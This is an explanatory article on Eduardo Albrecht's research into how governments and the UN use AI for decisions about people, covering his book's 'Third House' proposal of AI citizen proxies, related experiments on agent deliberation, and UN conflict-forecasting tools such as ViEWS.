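# Eduardo Albrecht on AI in government and at the United Nations

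## Albrecht's career and the book's account of automated government

Eduardo Albrecht is a political anthropologist at Mercy University in New York who studies how governments and international organizations use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people. Albrecht presents this work most fully in *Political Automation* (Oxford University Press, 2025), which compares such uses in several parts of the world. Albrecht's central claim is that states now hold so much data about their citizens that officials hand more and more decisions to software, while elected legislatures still work at the pace of speeches and votes. In the last chapter, Albrecht proposes a "Third House", a virtual legislative chamber in which AI representatives of citizens would set the rules for that software. The subject matters because welfare claimants and others subject to government decisions usually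 cannot go elsewhere, as customers who dislike a company's algorithm often can.

### Career

Albrecht earned his first degree at John Cabot University in Rome in 1999 and a doctorate in political anthropology at SOAS, part of the University of London, in 2010. Between the two degrees, he spent six years in the Italian nonprofit sector, where he founded and ran a civil rights organization called Rising South, according to John Cabot University's *Big Data in Politics*. His curriculum vitae in *Eduardo Albrecht*, from Columbia University's school of international affairs (SIPA), lists a post at Pukyong National University in Busan, South Korea, from 2009 to 2015 and one at Mercy since 2015.

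From 2013 to 2018 he also ran Ethnographic Edge, a London forecasting project. Its software measured the tone of mainstream news about a country, added search trends and blog activity, and looked for patterns that had preceded past swings in coverage. Researchers then used ethnographic methods to judge whether the signal made sense. International Policy Digest's *Ethnographic Edge’s Crystal Ball* describes the case of Turkey in June 2013, when the project registered a negative signal on June 3 and a positive one on June 18, and press attention rose and then fell accordingly. The same article reports 80% accuracy over two years of tests, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often a naive guess would have been right. The software forecast press coverage, not unrest, and the protests in Istanbul had begun several days before the first signal.

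Governments and development banks nonetheless wanted such tools. Between 2019 and 2022, before he wrote about machines that help governments decide, Albrecht led work on conflict-prediction software for the World Bank and the British foreign ministry, for use in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia, Ethiopia, Kenya and Ukraine. Mercy University's *Eduardo Zachary Albrecht* describes the method, which Albrecht calls "prosthetic ethnography". The software models online language together with satellite images and economic indicators, and fieldwork among the groups concerned corrects the models.

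In 2022 he became a senior fellow at the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research, a UN think tank in New York. That post has ended. An article of his from March 2025 still gave it as current, but United Nations University's *Eduardo Albrecht* now lists him among former personnel, and a mid-2026 interview describes the fellowship in the past tense. He remains a professor at Mercy and directs its program in international relations. Carnegie Council's *Eduardo Albrecht*, a profile from April 2026, lists him as also teaching at Columbia and the City University of New York, and as chief executive and co-founder of Dublr.ai, a company that builds AI stand-ins for real populations. He therefore has a commercial interest in the kind of remedy the book recommends.

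### AI governance and AI in governance

Albrecht told Wang (2025), in *AI in Government*, that the book is about what he calls AI in governance, the state's own use of AI on the people it governs. This differs from AI governance, which usually means a government regulating companies such as Meta or Microsoft. He said most existing rules concern what corporations do. In The Global Observatory's *Political Machines* (2025), he makes the same complaint about the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on technology that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The compact calls on technology companies to be more transparent about their AI systems but has no specific provision requiring transparency about the systems that governments deploy.

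Regulating companies and regulating government are not entirely separate. Albrecht notes in his article that the European Union's AI Act puts stricter requirements on high-risk systems, including those in government agencies, and that Canada has a method for assessing public algorithms before deployment. Governments buy much of their software from private contractors, so rules for those contractors also affect how governments use it. The distinction still matters because a government has less reason to be strict when it regulates its own software than when it regulates Meta.

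### How a political machine works

Albrecht calls an AI system that supports or automates government decisions a "political machine". Its data may come from tax files, street cameras, social media posts or satellites. Software assembles the data into a profile and compares it with a fixed rule or with patterns from past cases. The result is a classification, a score or a sum of money. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, uses automated profiling to determine which travelers receive extra scrutiny, and police departments use predictions to decide whom or what to watch. According to the publisher's description, which The Living Library's *Political Automation* reproduces, privacy, travel, public benefits and what a person may say in public are at stake.

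Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme that Albrecht cites, shows the whole sequence. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency. People with irregular work could therefore appear to have been overpaid. Officers had previously checked such discrepancies by hand, but the scheme largely dropped that step and left recipients to disprove the debts. It sent out thousands of wrong debt notices and ran for years before legal challenges exposed the fault. According to The Global Observatory article, the eventual settlement cost A$1.8 billion.

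Robodebt is also an awkward example because its core was an average that a clerk could work out by hand, which hardly anyone would call artificial intelligence. Albrecht can accept this, since he told Wang that AI is only one part of the machinery and that the deeper change is in how much data governments hold about each citizen. But a definition wide enough to include Robodebt also includes a great deal of ordinary office computing, some of it decades old, so anyone who wants to know whether political machines are spreading must first decide what to count.

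The human role in automated government varies. In the mid-2026 interview, the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Beyond Free Speech*, Albrecht said that in many cases almost no human remains in the process, and that in others an official sits on the sidelines, "co-thinking" with the machine. Official policy can be quite different. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, the chief AI officer of New York State, told a Carnegie Council panel in April 2026 that no state agency may let software decide anything without human oversight, and that she was deploying a generative AI tool across 51 agencies and 130,000 people. The principle dates from 2024, and she described putting it into practice as a matter of checklists, questionnaires and proofs. Neither account establishes how much judgment officials exercise, since someone who approves every recommendation from the software after a few seconds' look is still formally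 in charge.

Albrecht is most persuasive, and least dramatic, when he explains how the machines spread. He calls them mundane and "a little boring". An office with a small problem and more data than its staff can read buys or builds a tool, and another office does the same for a different problem. No cabinet decides to automate the state. Each step is too minor to debate in a legislature, and together they go unnoticed. He told Wang that a politician may not know how a local police agency uses AI.

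Albrecht concludes from this that humans cannot keep control of such systems unaided, which is a much bigger claim. One legislator's ignorance is partly a record-keeping problem, and governments have ways of dealing with those. Albrecht notes that Finland publishes a register of its AI systems, and Fournier-Tombs wants every New York agency to report its checks to a central dashboard. It is unclear whether such records can keep pace with the tools, but that depends at least as much on staff and budgets as on the limits of the human mind.

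### Four layers of data

Albrecht sorts the data that these machines use into four layers. The oldest is data about the body. States have taken fingerprints for well over a century, and software now also records facial geometry, vital signs and the way a person walks. Albrecht's example is China, where cameras with face recognition monitor public spaces in major cities. The Chinese government, which operates the cameras, credits them with reducing crime, but crime rates change for many reasons.

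At the next layer, emotion and thought, software infers a person's state of mind from a facial expression or a social media post, and an agency acts on the inference. Albrecht's 2025 article describes sentiment analysis and personality profiling without naming an agency that relies on them, but the EU-funded iBorderCtrl project fits the description. From 2016 to 2019, it tested software that estimated whether travelers were lying by analyzing their faces while an on-screen border guard questioned them. Albrecht objects to such tools not only because they make errors, but also because they ascribe a thought to someone who then has no standing to reply, "That's not what I'm thinking." He wants a right to freedom of thought that would give people that standing.

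The third layer covers a person's relationships, including whom they know and how they feel about other people, parties and political events. For several years in the 2010s, for example, the Chicago Police Department kept a list that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. An early version used arrest records to identify people who had been arrested together with someone later killed, so a person could rank high because of their acquaintances. The department dropped the program in 2019.

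The last kind of data concerns a person's surroundings, which for Albrecht include everything from air temperature to economic indicators and relations between states. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, uses such data in its Anticipatory Action Framework, which relies on predictions to release resources before a crisis has fully emerged. OCHA is not a government, but Albrecht counts the UN as one of the levels at which governing happens, along with cities, states, nations and the European Union. He also proposes another right, a sort of personal Freedom of Information Act that would let citizens see what the state holds on them. Data about surroundings are difficult to cover under this right because a rainfall forecast, for example, may determine which village gets help without being in anyone's file.

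In Albrecht's account, the four layers combine into a "digital version" of the citizen, which the state comes to deal with instead of the person. The examples support a weaker claim, since each draws mainly on one layer and belongs to a separate agency with its own purpose. The policing platform in Xinjiang, in western China, comes closer because it combines camera footage, phone checks and records of people's contacts. Elsewhere, the single digital double looks more like a forecast than a description, and it is hard to reconcile with Albrecht's own account of small tools spread across many offices. A welfare agency and a border agency may each hold a partial and mistaken version of the same woman without knowing about the other's.

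### Chapters, places and interviews

The book is organized around these layers. The first of its eleven chapters defines political machines and the last proposes the Third House. In between, chapters on places alternate with chapters on layers. California comes before "The Informatized Body", Europe before "Mechanics of Expression" (on emotions), Africa before "Digitized Biographies" (on relationships) and India before "The Eye of Nations" (on surroundings). A chapter on Kenya follows, without a paired layer chapter. A section of photographs follows each of the four layer chapters, which run to about 27 pages each, perhaps including the photographs. The place chapters run to between 10 and 17 pages, and the one on Africa as a whole has 16. They have room for scenes and voices, but hardly for a survey of any country's administration.

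The book draws mainly on the accounts of rights activists. Albrecht told John Cabot University's *Political Automation* that he did fieldwork in several regions and held in-depth interviews with civil rights campaigners who confront government AI. The choice makes sense for an anthropologist, because agencies seldom explain their software, and the people who sue them, file information requests or sit with those who have received a wrong notice often know more about its effects than anyone who will speak on the record. His 2025 article describes India's Internet Freedom Foundation, which has used public interest litigation to force more openness about government technology, and Kenya's Lawyers Hub, which runs workshops and forums on digital rights. He reports that such groups face systems that are hard to understand, contractors who plead commercial secrecy, and opponents with more money.

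Interviews and cases of this kind can establish that a system exists, what it did to particular people and how long the mistake took to surface. Comparing regions also shows that very different governments use the same sort of tool. These methods can't establish frequency, because activists hear from people whom a system has hurt and rarely from those whose claims went through in a day, and court cases are skewed in the same way. To find out how common political machines are, or what share of them work badly, a researcher would need to sample from a list of systems, and few governments keep one. Albrecht cites studies by AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog group, which found meaningful transparency measures in very few of the government systems surveyed. Nobody has measured the "rising tide" of automation he describes, so it remains an informed observer's judgment, though it may well be right.

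### The warning from James C. Scott

Albrecht's main warning draws on the work of James C. Scott, the American political scientist and anthropologist who wrote *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott argued that officials have to simplify things to manage them, and then mistake the simplified version for the real thing. His best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woods with straight rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cut. The first crop was excellent, but later ones failed because the foresters' tables had left out the undergrowth, insects and soil that the trees depended on.

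Albrecht expects the same thing to happen in government by data. Dealing with the digital version of a citizen is quick and cheap, so officials do more of it and congratulate themselves on their efficiency, while the actual person ends up, in his phrase, "on the outskirts". Officials can easily miss this because an office tends to judge its success from the same records it uses to make decisions. Under Robodebt, if a frightened pensioner paid a false debt, the accounts would have shown the payment as money recovered. The error became visible only when people outside the system contested it. Albrecht expects the illusion to grow until it reaches a tipping point and collapses, as he says many totalitarian and socialist experiments did.

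The collapse is the weakest part of the analogy. Scott argued that the worst disasters required both an authoritarian state to impose a grand scheme from above and a civil society too weak to resist it. The machines Albrecht describes spread from below, one office at a time. When one of them fails in a country with working courts, claimants suffer, sometimes for years, until a judge or a settlement ends it. That pattern suggests a long series of local injuries that nobody adds up, more than a general collapse.

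A defender of automated government could also object that Scott's planners failed because they lacked information, which the four layers of data would supply. But much of that data is inferred. If software has misread a traveler's nervousness as deceit, adding her contacts and travel history to the file will not correct the error and may make it seem more credible. Only she could correct it, and under most of the arrangements Albrecht describes, nobody asks her for an explanation.

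## The Third House: a proposed chamber of AI representatives

Albrecht proposes giving each person a digital representative as a remedy for a state that deals with people through their data. These representatives would sit in a Third House, added to the two chambers that many legislatures already have, and would legislate only on how government uses AI. Each "digital citizen" would be an AI proxy that expresses one person's political preferences. The publisher calls them "personal emissaries" in a description reproduced by The Living Library, and says the chamber rests on direct democracy because every citizen would have their own seat.

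Albrecht devotes the last 17 pages of the book's main text to the idea and has explained it further in interviews and articles. No scholarly review of the book seems to have appeared yet, though the bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes praise from Jean-Marie Guéhenno, a former head of UN peacekeeping.

### The argument

The case for the chamber, as Albrecht made it to Wang, has four steps:

1. Government software makes decisions faster, and in more offices, than any legislator can follow.
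2. AI systems influence how people behave, and no rule can stop them from doing so.
3. Citizens therefore need AI of their own to keep the balance of power with the state.
4. This political use of AI needs an institution to contain it, and existing legislatures are too slow to serve as one.

Albrecht compares government AI to an avalanche made of many snowballs, each a small tool in some office. He supports ordinary regulation but thinks it won't stop the avalanche, so he also wants citizens to use AI themselves. He doesn't believe that people can control "something that is not human" without machines of their own.

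Albrecht's claim about influence is the weakest part of his argument. Steering someone toward a choice is different from cutting off their benefits, and a legislature can forbid particular forms of either without abolishing all influence. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm. And if AI influence is as pervasive as Albrecht thinks, software will already have shaped the preferences that citizens give their proxies.

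### A fraud score before the chamber

An invented case shows how the chamber might work. A welfare agency wants software that gives every claimant a fraud score from 0 to 100 and suspends payments to anyone who scores above 80. Rosa, a cleaner whose hours change every week, claims benefits and fears that her uneven income will look suspicious.

Rosa already has a digital citizen, built from large amounts of her personal data. In his article for The Global Observatory, Albrecht proposes that people "drive" these proxies through preference settings or conversation. Rosa might tell hers that she would accept some undetected fraud if it meant nobody lost rent money over a mistake. Albrecht has not explained which prevails when her data and her instructions conflict, or what a proxy does for someone who never instructs it. He ties access to citizenship, so a foreign traveler whom Frontex profiles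 at the border would apparently have no proxy.

The score then has to reach the chamber. Albrecht wants digital citizens to examine political machines before the government uses them, so the agency would presumably submit its software in advance. He does not say who would set the agenda or how the chamber would learn of a tool that an agency had not reported.

Rosa's proxy then meets millions of others, including those of taxpayers who want stricter checks. Albrecht told John Cabot University that the proxies would negotiate and jointly decide the limits on government AI. He doesn't specify a voting rule or a debate format. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that a single discussion among millions of agents would require a great deal of computing power. They suggest using small committees that revise each other's proposals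 instead.

Agreement might also come too easily. The same researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, ran 1,000 deliberations in which AI agents represented simulated people and drafted rules for swarms of AI agents. Every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Disagreement lasted only when the researchers made the agents divide a fixed budget instead. Rosa's case resembles the budget task because it involves a trade-off. Nearly every proxy could endorse "fair and accurate" scoring, but the dispute is over how many innocent people may lose their payments for each cheat the agency catches.

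Suppose the proxies nevertheless agree on a rule that the agency may not suspend a payment because of a score until an official has heard the claimant. The publisher says the chamber would legislate, which implies that the rule would bind the agency. Albrecht likens the chamber to another layer on a sandwich and expects existing institutions to influence its shape. He does not settle whether parliament or a court could overturn the rule, or who would check that the agency obeyed it.

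A binding rule also has to be precise, and some evidence suggests that proxies write vague ones. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and a voting method picks the winner. The researchers compared this procedure with nine other ways of producing a joint statement. Its statements represented the agents' views best, but two AI judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how ready they were to be put into practice. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but represented the agents' views less well.

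Albrecht calls his vision of the Third House conceptual and decades away. At the April 2026 panel, whose transcript is in Carnegie Council's *L'éthique des agents IA dans la gouvernance mondiale* (2026), he said that the institution's form was "not my job". That is reasonable for an anthropologist, but he leaves open most of the questions that would determine who held power.

### Are legislatures too slow?

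Rosa's case seems to weaken the argument from speed. The software might rescore every claimant overnight, but the chamber would need to make the rule about hearings only once. Parliaments already set general rules and leave individual decisions, such as tax assessments, to agencies, courts and auditors. A chamber that makes rules needs machine speed only if agencies change their software so often that the rules become outdated.

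The number of systems is a better argument, since nobody can regulate a tool they don't know exists. Public registers like Finland's could help, but they depend on agencies' cooperation. New York City set up a task force on automated decisions in 2018, and its members complained that the city never gave them a list of the systems in use. They had no legal power to demand one, which a chamber of proxies would need.

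Robodebt suggests that a lack of rules may not be the main problem, since Australian law already did not allow the welfare agency to raise debts from averaged income alone. Officials ignored that law, and they could have ignored a rule from a Third House too. Stronger auditors or free lawyers for claimants would probably have ended the scheme sooner.

Albrecht replies that even a brilliant legislator has human limits, while the tools keep "replicating and replicating". But a legislature's staff and auditors can use AI themselves, which would give citizens some of the counterweight Albrecht wants without a new chamber.

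Albrecht told Wang that he thinks in cycles of hundreds of years, and that over such a period parliaments may become largely ceremonial, as the British and Japanese monarchies have. In the mid-2026 Ralph Bunche Institute interview, he said that human representatives would eventually be "out of a job" because they would be too slow and too often wrong for a government run by machines.

The chamber's remit is narrow, but if software comes to run welfare, policing and borders, whoever makes the rules for that software will largely govern all three. This may happen over centuries, but such a distant forecast is not evidence that parliaments are failing now. The monarchies' loss of power is also a poor precedent, because that power went to people whom voters could remove.

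### Consent, drift and mental laziness

Albrecht named three dangers in the mid-2026 interview, and the gravest is that a government might treat inferred preferences as consent. Officials could announce that they had consulted a synthetic sample, a set of AI-generated respondents standing in for the population, and that the people had therefore agreed. Albrecht calls this tyrannical. He answers that a proxy can carry information about a person's wishes, but authority comes only from the person. He calls the link that preserves this authority "tethering". His company, Dublr.ai, is trying to build such links by consulting representatives of real communities.

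The distinction between information and authority is sound. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested how well language models can predict people's political preferences. He used choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential campaign. He trained the models on half of the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding such predictions to a small sample also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

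That accuracy is useful for a poll, but treating the predictions as consent would mean speaking wrongly for people on nearly one choice in four, and more often for conservatives and people without a degree. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and had no interview to work from, so Rosa's proxy should do better. But higher accuracy would not give it the authority to speak for her. If Rosa and millions of other busy people must approve every rule, the chamber can move only as fast as they do. If she approves her proxy once and then forgets about it, the government is back to treating inferences as consent. Albrecht has not said how tight the tether between person and proxy should be.

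He also worries that proxies will deliberate among themselves and drift away from the people they represent. He again proposes tethering, saying that citizens must "plug back in", but he doesn't describe how. Habermolt, which Albrecht apparently meant when he mentioned an experiment called "Habermoot", already lets users correct anything their agents have written and sends them a weekly reminder. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but an option that so few people use does little to tether agents to their users.

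Drift may even begin before the proxies start debating. On Habermolt, the opinions that agents wrote from stored memory were more alike (an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions written from memory reflected the model's own leanings on a topic instead of what the agent knew about its user. A fresh interview before each debate might help, but it would take up some of the time that proxies are supposed to save.

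The remaining danger is that citizens stop thinking about politics. Albrecht is optimistic, arguing that nobody needs to plow by hand when there is a tractor, and that people who hand routine political work to machines will have more time to discuss values. But in his interview with Wang, he defined mental laziness as letting AI decide what is right and wrong, and also described proxies doing this for the political machines. How many innocent claimants should suffer so that the agency can catch a cheat is the sort of judgment he wants people to keep. The tractor comparison is also misleading, because people often work out what they want by arguing about it, whereas a plowed field is the same whoever plows it.

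The best evidence on this point is mildly encouraging. Anthis and colleagues tested three ways for 746 people in the United States to help divide AI safety budgets. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 when an agent interviewed them and spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI took their input and decided alone. Their preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent did so for them, so delegating did not stop them from reconsidering. But these were short sessions with paid volunteers, and they can't show what happens to voters whose proxies have handled politics for ten years.

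AI can also let people practice the work instead of doing it for them. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool, based on interviews with real people, in which users revise a policy and see how predicted support for it changes. This seems a better answer to mental laziness than a proxy, although it takes time that many people say they don't have.

### Who controls the software

Eli Karetny, who interviewed Albrecht for the Ralph Bunche Institute, said that his feed on X was supposed to reflect his own choices, but programmers kept changing the algorithm for the company's purposes. He asked what would prevent the same thing from happening to a digital representative. Albrecht pointed to transparency rules, audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as a first line of defense, and then returned to the problem of mental laziness. His answer is awkward for his own argument, because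 if human regulators can audit the software behind millions of digital citizens, they can surely audit a fraud score.

César Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist who proposed software representatives in a 2018 talk, gives a fuller answer in *Augmented Democracy*. He would keep each person's data in a store that person controls and let them choose the algorithm from an open market, much as people choose an email provider. He concedes that such decentralized systems are harder to improve.

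A market would limit the power of any one company, but it would not make the proxies equal or independent. In 5,947 deliberations among agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence on the result than those running on four other models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. On Habermolt, agents that users ran on outside software produced opinions just as alike as those of the site's own agents, even though the outside agents presumably used a wider range of models.

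Hidalgo's proposal covers more subjects than Albrecht's but gives the AI representatives less power. His "digital twins" would predict how their owners would vote on any bill before a parliament, but the results would be unofficial. He says he never meant to hand democracy over to "a senate of digital twins", whereas Albrecht wants something close to such a senate for government AI. Staunæs and Malý's "synthetic chamber" is closer to Albrecht's proposal because it would be a constitutional institution.

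Hidalgo's premise, that people lack the time and attention for many decisions, is also easier to check. In Madrid, residents could help direct about €30 million of city spending, yet few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. His order of work is also safer, because an unofficial chamber could vote on real fraud-score rules for years, while people compared its decisions with parliament's, before anyone gave it power over Rosa's rent.

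### Two rights and a class divide

The two rights that Albrecht wants against state profiling would also keep citizens in control of their AI representatives. The first is the right to know what data the state holds, which he says people should get as a few simple pictures rather than a giant spreadsheet. The second is the right to freedom of thought, which he derives from freedom of speech. Free speech protects people because it lets them deliberate and so hold policy to account, but if an agency acts on what software infers about their thoughts, it may decide before anyone has spoken. A fraud score is a fairly good example, because it is an inference that Rosa intends to deceive.

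Neither right depends on a Third House. With both rights, Rosa could see that the score was based on her irregular hours and dispute what the agency inferred from them. EU residents already have a version of the right to know, since data protection law lets them request the data that most public bodies hold about them. Freedom of thought would also have to protect Rosa from her own digital citizen, which exists to infer what she thinks. At the Carnegie Council panel, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs suggested that citizens could call out models that misrepresented them, and Albrecht agreed.

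He expects a new class divide between people who can direct AI and people who are subject to it. He thinks this would be more insidious than older divisions, because people in the lower class might believe that their government is just without knowing how they got that impression. His remedy is to give every citizen access to AI.

Equal access might not be enough. In the experiment, Anthis and colleagues found that simulated people gained influence by telling their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. A taxpayer who knew these tricks could have more influence than Rosa even if both used the same software. The researchers suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but have not tested this.

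Alexis Crews, a fellow panelist who works on responsible AI, was "not quite sold" on digital citizens. She asked how they would represent communities whose languages the models handle poorly, and whether people want the government to use their data in this way. Albrecht replied that AI translation can bring speakers of minority languages into debates that now exclude them. Translation helps Spanish speakers in an English-language meeting more than it helps speakers of a language with little written text. He also said that governments already have too much data, and that his proposal would add none and only let people see and influence how officials use it. But a digital citizen would need a detailed record of Rosa's political opinions to represent her, and her welfare agency has no reason to hold such a record today.

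## Conflict prediction at the UN and international rules for government AI

Two years before *Political Automation* appeared, Albrecht considered how the UN should decide whether predictive technologies, which use past data to estimate where or when political violence will occur, are safe to use. In *Predictive Technologies in Conflict Prevention*, a discussion paper for UN University, Albrecht (2023) advised the UN to follow the precautionary principle, testing and restricting a technology that may cause serious harm before using it widely. But he expected these tools to become central to conflict prevention, and warned that too much caution would also have drawbacks.

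### How a conflict forecast works

Albrecht describes ViEWS, a free public forecasting service from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). It divides Africa into squares of 55 by 55 kilometers. The researchers combine records of past violence with data on the economy, climate, geography and political institutions. Software identifies which combinations came before deaths in earlier years, then applies those patterns to the latest figures. In 2023 the system produced a monthly probability of fatal political violence in each square, up to three years ahead. PRIO's *VIEWS* describes a larger system that also covers the Middle East and estimates the number of deaths.

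According to PRIO (2025), ViEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. But wars often last for years, so repeating the previous year's list would also have got many of them right. Forecasts can also change quickly. The estimate for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month to 4,300 battle deaths, still well below the 7,200 already recorded in 2025.

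Small areas are harder to forecast than countries. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a competing model, compares predictions for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. The competing model predicted eight such squares. ViEWS had largely reproduced the previous year's map of deaths with blurred edges. A single border that a competitor picked can't settle which model is better, but it does show how much land false warnings can cover. At least 12 of the 19 warnings were false, and 12 squares cover about 36,000 square kilometers, an area larger than Belgium. Albrecht ends his paper by saying that academics have produced tools that "can accurately predict conflict", a claim that is more true for countries than for small areas.

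The ViEWS team seldom learns how others use its forecasts. In PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a UN-hosted fund, the team writes that the British, German and Canadian governments use them, but that political sensitivities usually keep the details secret. ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, publishes a risk map that draws on ViEWS.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is working with the ViEWS team to design a way to finance early action against food crises. It aims to feed the forecasts automatically into the rules for making decisions. The scheme had not launched by February 2026. It would come closer to a political machine than a risk map does, because a forecast could help determine who receives money.

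### Forecasting from what leaders say

Albrecht had earlier helped to build a different kind of forecast. In *The relationship between influential actors' language and violence* (2019), Mahony, Albrecht and Sensoy tested whether the public language of powerful Kenyans could signal coming violence. Experts on Kenya helped choose 30 people, mostly national politicians, and the researchers collected 6,100 of their tweets from 2012 to 2017. Commercial software scored the tweets for positive, negative and violent language using word lists.

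The researchers then gave a machine-learning model 30 days of scores at a time, along with counts of riots, attacks on civilians and other incidents. The model predicted whether average deaths from political violence over a coming period would be more than 25% above the overall average. They trained it on data from 2012 to 2015 and tested it on 2016 and 2017.

The model was right nearly 85% of the time when predicting 100 to 125 days ahead, but did badly at five or ten days. Mahony and colleagues suggest that leaders' words may take time to have an effect, but the test may have been too small to tell. With a 100-day window, the correct answers for consecutive days depend on 99 of the same days, so the two test years contain only about seven separate periods. One of those years also had a disputed presidential election.

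The tweets may have contributed little to the result. Each person averaged about one every 11 days, and the researchers did not separate the effect of the tweets from that of the incident counts. They claimed only an association between language and violence, and acknowledged that the software missed coded threats and that their list omitted many local figures who might mobilize people.

Online language can be unreliable evidence because someone may have manufactured it. In a 2024 report on disinformation and peacebuilding in sub-Saharan Africa, Albrecht and his UN University colleagues examined how AI-altered information could make violent conflict worse. A model that analyzes tweets could misclassify an organized campaign as public anger and raise a false alarm. The campaign could also provoke real violence, making the alarm correct even though the model had misidentified the cause.

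### The UN's monitoring tools

Albrecht discusses three UN tools most closely, all of which recorded events and opinions without forecasting anything. Peacekeepers used SAGE, a database, to log incidents such as armed clashes. Qatalog followed public radio talk shows and Twitter in 39 languages. It came from UN Global Pulse, the UN's innovation lab. The lab's *Experimenting with Big Data and AI to Support Peace and Security* describes earlier trials of the approach on Facebook posts in Somalia and radio discussions in Uganda. Sparrow, from the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), separated real political conversation on Twitter from posts by automated accounts.

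All three might have supplied data for forecasts, and Albrecht gives several reasons why they had not. The quality of SAGE's records varied by place and period, and the records described events but not the people or circumstances behind them. Informants were also at risk, because UN analysts often rely on local people for information and armed groups may attack anyone they suspect of providing it. Those groups would have more reason to attack if the information helped decide where peacekeepers went.

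Social media had other gaps, since many war zones have poor internet access and people use the platforms differently from place to place. Albrecht also mentions automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily) and start-ups that build peace tools without knowing much about peacebuilding.

Work on prediction was already under way elsewhere in the UN. DPPA's *Innovation 2023 Factsheet* (2023) describes a tool in development for Central Africa that would forecast conflicts linked to the seasonal movement of livestock up to six months ahead. The factsheet also confirms that Sparrow was in use in 2022.

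SAGE is still in use in 2026 and is spreading as part of Unite Aware, a platform the UN introduced in its missions in Cyprus, the Central African Republic and South Sudan in 2024 and 2025. A further UN project for 2026 covers the Congo mission and three others. The platform's main modules log incidents, plan patrols and display the results on maps and dashboards, so it remains a monitoring tool.

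The other two, Sparrow and Qatalog, are harder to trace. DPPA's current list of innovation projects doesn't include Sparrow. UNHCR's *Social listening tools mapping*, which peacekeeping staff compiled, includes a Global Pulse radio monitor called Unite Wave but not Qatalog. Both relied on Twitter, which restricted access to its data in 2023, according to Crisis Group. The restriction may have hurt them, but their absence from a list doesn't prove that the UN shut them down.

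Budget cuts may now be a bigger obstacle to forecasting than software. Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the UN's peacekeeping chief, said in April 2026 that closed bases and reduced air support were creating "blind spots", according to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping missions under strain as funding cuts and new threats grow* (2026). SAGE depends on people in the field to enter what they see. If patrols stop visiting a valley, the entries stop too, and a model trained on the database could wrongly indicate that the valley is peaceful.

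### One label for many militias

Even a complete database depends on the categories officials choose. Albrecht takes his example from Dirk Druet, who studied peacekeeping technology for the UN in 2021. When the UN mission in the Congo simplified the form staff use to enter incidents in SAGE, it merged many Mayi-Mayi groups, a loose family of local militias, into a single category of perpetrator.

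Suppose one militia in the north carried out 20 attacks last year, while another in the south, formed to guard its village, carried out none. A model can identify the northern group as dangerous if the two have separate labels, but under a shared label they appear in the database as one armed movement with 20 attacks and a presence in both places. A model that uses the shared label could raise its forecast of violence for the south, and the mission might start watching the villagers because of the northern group's attacks. Two unconnected groups that attacked in the same week could also look like allies.

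Albrecht concludes that the slightest change in categories can change who the model predicts will be violent. He cites no measurement of this effect, which could be tested simply by running one model on the same incidents with merged and separate labels. Separate labels can also leave a model very little data to learn from, as with a militia that has only three recorded incidents. ViEWS avoids part of the problem because it forecasts where people will die without predicting which militia will kill them.

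Albrecht wants UN member states to work toward agreed categories through an open and inclusive process. But a government fighting a militia has an interest in whether the UN calls the militia terrorist, and villagers have no seat at the UN. An agreement among states could serve villagers worse than a carelessly written form does. Involving them is hard even for researchers who take no side in the war. The ViEWS team gave itself two out of five when asked how far local and national actors had taken part in its work.

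### Three gaps

Better categories would not remove what Albrecht calls the logical gaps in prediction. One of these is the "prediction gap", an idea he takes from Rainer Mühlhoff, a German researcher on the ethics of data. A model's predictions about a person or group are based mostly on data about other people. It may mark one village as dangerous because villages with similar incomes and histories turned violent. Removing names from the data does not solve this, because the model can still infer something about one person from what others have disclosed.

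Any judgment from experience has this feature. Few people object when a doctor estimates a patient's risk from earlier patients, because the patient usually benefits and can refuse treatment, but a village under surveillance may not benefit and cannot refuse. How serious the gap is therefore depends on what people do with the forecast. Sending food early to the wrong valley wastes money, but sending soldiers there could start a fight.

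The "temporal gap" is the gap between harm that certain people suffer now and benefits that are only projected. If an army closes a grazing route because of a forecast for next spring, the herders lose their pasture today. If no clash follows, it is hard to tell whether the closure prevented one or the forecast was wrong. Albrecht warns that interest groups can use distant benefits to excuse present harm.

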